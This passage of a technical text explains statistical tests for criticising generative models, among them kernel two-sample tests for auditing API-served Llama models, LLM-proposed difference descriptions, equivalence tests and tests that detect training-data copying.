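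The Hamming kernel needed the fewest samples in practice. Gao and colleagues used the beginnings of 25 Wikipedia passages as prompts, with completions of up to 50 tokens. With 10 completions per prompt from each of the two models being compared, the kernel's median power was 77.4% against watermarked models and models stored at lower numerical precision. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

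They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 failed. At the 1% significance level they used, they would expect less than one failure by chance. A failure shows that a service's output differed from the published model's, but not why. The MMD was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on coding problems, partly because two models can give different wrong answers.

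A later study, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), found that the Hamming test had much lower power for small changes. On lower-precision versions of smaller models, its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to the 5% rate of false rejections. The difference may come partly from what each study tested, since the 77.4% is a median that includes watermarks and 4-bit models. Cai and colleagues also set the threshold by permutation, which Gao and colleagues say can reduce power somewhat compared with drawing extra samples from the published model.

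Removing the randomness of sampling makes small changes much easier to detect. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) has the service and the checker use the same random seed, so that more than 98% of tokens match exactly when both run the same model. The checker can then detect a 4-bit version almost perfectly within 300 tokens, whereas each sample in Gao and colleagues' test contained up to 12,500 tokens.

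This method requires a reference model that the checker can run again, so it cannot compare a language model with human writers. Human-written passages also usually have only one real continuation, so a string kernel that compares completions only within a prompt has no pairs of real continuations to average. The checker would need several people to continue each passage, or a kernel that compares texts across prompts.

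### Differences stated in words

Most of these features do not tell the critic what is wrong. A Fréchet distance of 20 gives no hint of which images to look at, and a single one of the 2,048 Inception features seldom has an obvious meaning. A language model can instead suggest differences in plain English, which the critic then tests:

1. Show a language model some generated and some real texts, and ask how they differ.
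2. Turn each answer into a question with a yes-or-no answer, such as "Does this text ask the reader a question?"
3. Have a second language model answer it for texts that the first one did not see, without knowing which are real.
4. Compare the share of yes answers in the two samples, and correct for the number of questions.

Each question is a feature map with two possible values. Splitting the texts keeps the p-values valid even if the language model's suggestions are poor. If it suggests 20 differences, the critic tests each at the 0.0025 level. Suppose 18% of generated texts and 30% of real ones contain a question to the reader. With 200 texts on each side, the p-value is about 0.005, which is too high to pass. With 500 on each side, it is about 0.00001, which passes.

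In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to propose descriptions and ranked them by how well they separated a larger set of texts. On 54 tasks with known answers, their best system produced a description similar to the human one 76% of the time, compared with 7% for a smaller GPT-3 without fine-tuning or ranking. GPT-3 is now very old, so these figures are weak evidence of what current models can do. They do show that a plausible first description can be wrong, which is why it matters to check descriptions on more texts.

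VisDiff, from *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), does the same for images. It captions each image, prompts a language model to propose differences between the two sets of captions, and uses CLIP to rank the proposals against the images. The captions are a feature map, so if none of them mentions the slant of a handwritten 1 or a faint checkerboard pattern, the language model has no evidence for proposing it as a difference.

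*CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to predictive checks. A language model proposes summary statistics for a scientific model and its data, and a hypothesis test identifies which discrepancies are significant. When Li and colleagues planted errors in models, the system reliably found them without reporting false ones. However, planted errors are clearly defined, and a real model's faults may be harder to put into words.

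A result can be significant even if its English description is wrong, because the p-value applies to the second language model's answers, not to the description. If that model tends to call long texts "formal", and the generator writes texts that are too long, the critic will conclude that the generator is too formal. She can check this by reading some of the texts and by comparing generated and real texts of similar length.

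Sparse autoencoders also provide readable features. These networks turn a language model's internal activity into a long list of features, most of them inactive for any given text. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. A critic can count how often each feature is active in generated and real text, without asking a language model for suggestions. But with 16,000 features, an overall significance level of 5% leaves about 0.0003% for each test. A feature active in 16% of generated texts and 10% of real ones would not be significant at that level with 1,000 texts on each side. The critic can use a less strict level by choosing a few promising features on one part of the data and testing only those on the rest. The labels can also be wrong, so the critic still has to read the texts in which a feature is active.

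## What a rejection shows and what a pass shows

The p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model's error, so neither a rejection nor a pass shows by itself whether the model is good or bad.

### Enough data will reject any model

Every fitted model is an approximation, so its distribution differs at least slightly from the data's. Suppose 30% of real texts contain a question to the reader, but only 29% of a model's texts do. The table gives the chance that a two-sided test comparing the two shares rejects the model at the 5% level.

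| Texts from each source | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rejection | 8% | 34% | over 99% |

The model and its error are the same in every column. In *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, Liu and Gandy (2026) quote a textbook's warning that very large samples "invariably produce statistically significant lack of fit".

One remedy is to report the size of the error with an interval. If the observed gap is one percentage point, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.4 points with 100,000 texts on each side, so the error is real but small. With 1,000 texts on each side, it runs from −3 to 5 points, so the model passes the test but could still be producing far too few questions.

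A confidence interval helps most when the statistic has a plain meaning. If a classifier distinguishes model samples from held-out data with 55% accuracy on 1,000 test points, the interval for its accuracy is about 52% to 58%, and the lower end implies that at least 4% of the model's probability is misplaced. The upper end does not limit the model's error, because a better classifier might be more accurate.

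Gelman treats all his models as false and checks them to learn their limits, not to reject them. Whether an error of one point matters depends on what people use the model for. A model whose samples contain slightly too few questions may be fine for drafting text but unsuitable for studying how often writers address their readers.

### Testing against a tolerance

The critic can also build a tolerance into the null hypothesis. Let θ be the largest MMD she is willing to accept. She can then run either of two tests:

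- In a robust test, the null hypothesis is that the true MMD is at most θ. A rejection shows that the model's error exceeds the tolerance.
- In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the true MMD is at least θ. A rejection shows that the error is within the tolerance.

Equivalence tests come from drug research, where a manufacturer has to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an existing one. Liu and Gandy developed versions for the MMD and the kernel Stein discrepancy. Their bootstrap test for the MMD relies on the triangle inequality. If P̂ and Q̂ are the samples from the model P and the data distribution Q, then

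MMD(P, Q) ≤ MMD(P̂, Q̂) + MMD(P̂, P) + MMD(Q̂, Q).

The last two terms are sampling errors. To estimate how large they could be, the test repeatedly resamples both samples with replacement, measures the MMD between each resample and its original, and adds the two distances. Let η be the 95th percentile of these sums. The model counts as equivalent to the data if MMD(P̂, Q̂) + η is below θ.

Suppose θ is 0.10 and η is 0.06. An estimate below 0.04 shows that the model is within the tolerance, and an estimate above 0.16 shows that it is not. An estimate in between is inconclusive, and the critic needs more data.

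A simpler version of the equivalence test uses a normal approximation and has more power than the bootstrap version. But in Liu and Gandy's experiments with small tolerances, it too often classed models at or beyond the limit as equivalent, including when handwritten 3s were mixed into a sample of 1s. The bootstrap version kept such errors to about 5%.

Choosing θ is harder. Liu and Gandy suggest the smallest value that lets a perfect model pass the test with a chosen probability, such as 80%. That value shrinks as the samples grow, so it reflects the test's precision rather than how much error users can accept. With few held-out points, a critic using this rule would tolerate a large error.

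She can instead set the tolerance from an error she would accept. If a share ε of the model's samples come from the wrong distribution R and the rest from the data's distribution Q, the MMD is exactly ε × MMD(R, Q). To allow 2% of the samples to be 3s when all should be 1s, she estimates the MMD between real 3s and real 1s and multiplies it by 0.02. This tolerance may still let through much larger errors of other kinds. The fast ripple in the earlier example put 32% of the probability in the wrong place, but its MMD was only about 0.008.

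### Which of two models is closer to the data

A team choosing between two imperfect models may only need to know which is closer to the data. Bounliphone, Belilovsky and colleagues (2015), in *A Test of Relative Similarity for Model Selection in Generative Models*, test the null hypothesis that model A is at least as close as model B, as measured by the MMD. The critic estimates MMD² between each model and the same held-out data, and computes

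z = (MMD²_A − MMD²_B) / √(s_A² + s_B² − 2c),

where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two estimates and c is their covariance. A large positive z is evidence that B is closer, and the p-value is Φ(−z).

Using the same held-out data for both models makes the comparison more precise. An unusual held-out sample tends to raise or lower both estimates together, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the shared error. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.003 and their correlation is 0.8, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.0019, compared with 0.0042 if they were uncorrelated. The normal approximation requires both models to differ from the data, which is safe to assume for most models but not when both are nearly perfect.

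Bounliphone and colleagues tried the test on variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that learn to compress images and can generate new ones by decoding random noise. They compared a reference VAE for handwritten digits with five others of different sizes. In every comparison, the test selected the model with the better lower bound on its log-likelihood.

*Informative Features for Model Comparison* compares the fit of two models at a few test locations, so the result also shows where one model fits better. The critic can specify the locations or optimise them as before. One version uses samples from the two models, and another uses their scores.

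A relative test cannot show that the winner is good enough to use. If both models omit the same tenth of the data, one of them can still win easily.

### How a model that copies its training data can pass

A pass is evidence for a model only if the test had enough power to detect the errors that matter. Ordinary two-sample tests often miss copying, so a model that replays a million stored images can pass.

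Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020) measured how strongly common scores favour a model that only stores training images in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*. On CIFAR-10, the stored training set had an FID of 5.63 against the test images, while a GAN had 38.6. On small ImageNet images, storing 1,024 training images was enough to beat a GAN's FID.

Drawing many more samples can expose a model that only copies stored images, because the images start to repeat. A thousand draws from 50,000 stored images contain about ten repeated pairs on average. Gulrajani and colleagues trained a network on 25 million inputs to separate real images from generated ones. With so many draws, the network could learn to recognise the stored images. It gave the stored training set a worse score than the GAN, 14.62 against 12.97, where lower is better.

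The three-sample test looks for copying directly by also using the training set. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, set it out as follows:

1. Find the distance from each of n held-out points to its nearest training point.
2. Do the same for each of m model samples.
3. Compare every model sample with every held-out point, and let U be the number of pairs in which the model sample is further from the training set.
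4. Compute Z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12).

If the model matches the data distribution, its samples should be further away in about half the pairs, and Z is approximately standard normal. A very negative Z means the samples are unusually close to the training data. With 1,000 points of each kind, Z is about −3.9 if the model samples are further away in only 45% of pairs.

A model can copy in one region and fit badly in another, and the two effects may cancel. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the data into clusters, compute Z in each and take a weighted average. For a VAE trained on handwritten digits, Z was −8.54 in one cluster and 3.30 in another.

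Another experiment used a model that adds a little noise to stored training points. As the noise shrank and the samples approached exact copies, the averaged Z fell sharply, but the Fréchet distance and a precision-and-recall score hardly changed. A three-sample MMD test, which compares how far the model's samples and the held-out data are from the training set, also failed to detect the copying.

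Clusters help only if they separate the copied regions from the rest. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) points out that a model could copy in regions too complicated for standard clustering to find. The paper gives another method guaranteed to detect local copying with enough data.

### Closeness to the training set does not prove copying

Samples can be close to the training data even if the model was not fitted to it. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, give an example with ten-dimensional standard normal data. Their model draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.7, without using the training set. Its samples fall nearer the centre, where real points are dense, so they are close to both training and held-out points. With 200 training and 200 held-out points, Z was −9.8.

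This raises doubts about Meehan and colleagues' earlier finding of negative values of Z for BigGAN, a large image generator, at most settings of a control that trades variety for image quality. Lower settings concentrate the samples, which could make Z negative without any copying. Meehan and colleagues also had only 50 held-out images for each kind of picture.

Majhi and Bagchi pool the training and held-out points, repeatedly reshuffle the "training" labels, and recompute the statistic each time. If a model had not been trained on the training images, its samples should resemble them no more than they resemble held-out images from the same source. This swap test gave a p-value of 0.91 in the normal example and 0.0005 when a model copied a fifth of its samples.

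They then examined 28 image generators, four that copied heavily and 24 that copied almost nothing. The table shows how many generators each method flagged when the held-out images came, wherever possible, from a random split.

| Method | Copiers flagged, out of 4 | Others flagged, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Z compared with a normal distribution | 4 | 10 |
| Swap test on the share of samples whose nearest real image is a training image | 4 | 7 |
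| Swap test on the number of near-duplicates | 4 | 0 |

The seven rejections in the middle row are correct, because those models depend on their particular training images. Their samples tend to resemble those images without reproducing any. To test for copying, the critic should therefore count only samples that are almost identical to a real image. This count was also more sensitive than the nearest-image share. When Majhi and Bagchi planted ten copies among 500 samples, the count detected them in every trial, while the nearest-image share needed about 50 copies to be reliable.

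The swap test is exact only if the training and held-out images are a random split of one collection. No such split exists for the image generator Stable Diffusion, so Majhi and Bagchi had to assume that their comparison images were similar enough.

Passing a distance-based test also does not show that a model protects privacy. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) examined synthetic data tables and found that these tests consistently missed leaks. A synthetic record can reproduce a value that identifies one person even when its other values are far from that person's.

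### Models tuned to the test

A test can be lenient, much like a posterior predictive check, when developers train the model to minimise the same statistic used to test it. The test can still be valid on new data, but training has already removed the differences that the statistic is most sensitive to, so a pass is weaker evidence about other errors.

The Inception Score is higher when a classifier labels images confidently and the images cover many classes. Gulrajani and colleagues cite work in which training directly on this score produced images that looked like noise but scored extremely well. A score can also mislead developers who don't train on it. *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) describes a competition with more than 11,000 submissions in which memorising training images was strongly associated with better Inception Scores and FIDs.

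The bias is not always large. Bounliphone and colleagues used their relative test to compare 48 networks trained to minimise an MMD. In three of four design comparisons, the designs that did better on the test also had higher estimated likelihoods. In the fourth, the likelihoods were too close to rank the designs. But researchers often estimate likelihood for such networks with a kernel density estimate, which is closely related to the MMD, so a statistic with different features would be a more independent check.

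Held-out data lose their value if a team keeps revising a model until it passes. Suppose ten versions share a flaw that the test detects 80% of the time. If the results were independent, at least one version would pass about 89% of the time.

Reusing the same held-out data can also lead a team to fit its model to chance features of that sample. Suppose 30% of all real texts contain a question, but 32% of the held-out texts do. A team that keeps adjusting its model to match the held-out texts will end up with a model that generates too many questions but still gets a good test result. This is easy to do by accident when following Box's cycle of criticism and revision. The team should keep a final set that it uses only once, as a critic needs fresh data to confirm a peak in the witness function.

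### Dependent and duplicated data

A test can also reject a perfect model because the held-out points are not independent. Suppose a critic takes 20 real sentences from each of 50 documents, and the lengths of two sentences from the same document have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the mean length is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times what it would be for independent sentences.

If she compares them with 1,000 independent sentences from a perfect model, a permutation test on mean length at the 5% level will reject about 16% of the time. Generating more sentences raises this rate, up to about 25% with an unlimited number, because all the variation the test neglects is in the data. If she cannot take each sentence from a different document, as in the first permutation test, she can have the model write whole documents and reshuffle documents instead of sentences.

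Duplicates are an extreme form of dependence. Suppose every held-out photograph appears twice, and the critic uses an MMD test with a very small bandwidth. Then almost the only pairs with any similarity are the duplicates, and the correct labelling puts both copies of each photograph on the data side. Most relabellings separate many of the copies, so the test will almost always reject, however good the model is.

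Duplicates can have the opposite effect in a search for copying. If the held-out set contains copies of training images, its distances to the training set are also small, so a copying model stands out less. Duplicates within the training set can also hide copying from tests that flag a sample when its nearest training image is much closer than the second nearest, because a copy of an image that appears twice is about equally close to both. *Learning $\omega$-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) therefore removes near-duplicates before running such a test.

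### Why more model samples cannot replace held-out data

The mean-shift example showed that extra model samples raise a test's power only to a limit. When the distributions differ, Liu and Gandy give the large-sample variance of the estimated MMD² as

4(σ₁²/n + σ₂²/m),

where n is the number of held-out points, m is the number of model samples, and σ₁² and σ₂² measure the variation that each sample contributes. Increasing m shrinks only the second term. If σ₁ and σ₂ are equal and there are 100 held-out points, going from 100 to 1,000 model samples reduces the standard deviation by about 26%. Going from 1,000 to an unlimited number reduces it by only another 5%.

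A powerful classifier can overfit a small held-out set. Gulrajani and colleagues evaluated 64 GANs with their network-based score, using both 10,000 and 1.29 million held-out images. The smaller set gave biased scores, but they correlated strongly with those from the larger set. A small held-out set may therefore be enough to rank models even when its scores don't accurately measure how far each model is from the data.

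A test is less able to detect that a model is missing a rare kind of data. If a kind makes up 1% of real images, a random set of 100 held-out images has a 37% chance of containing none. If the set contains none and the model never produces that kind, drawing more model samples won't reveal that it is missing.
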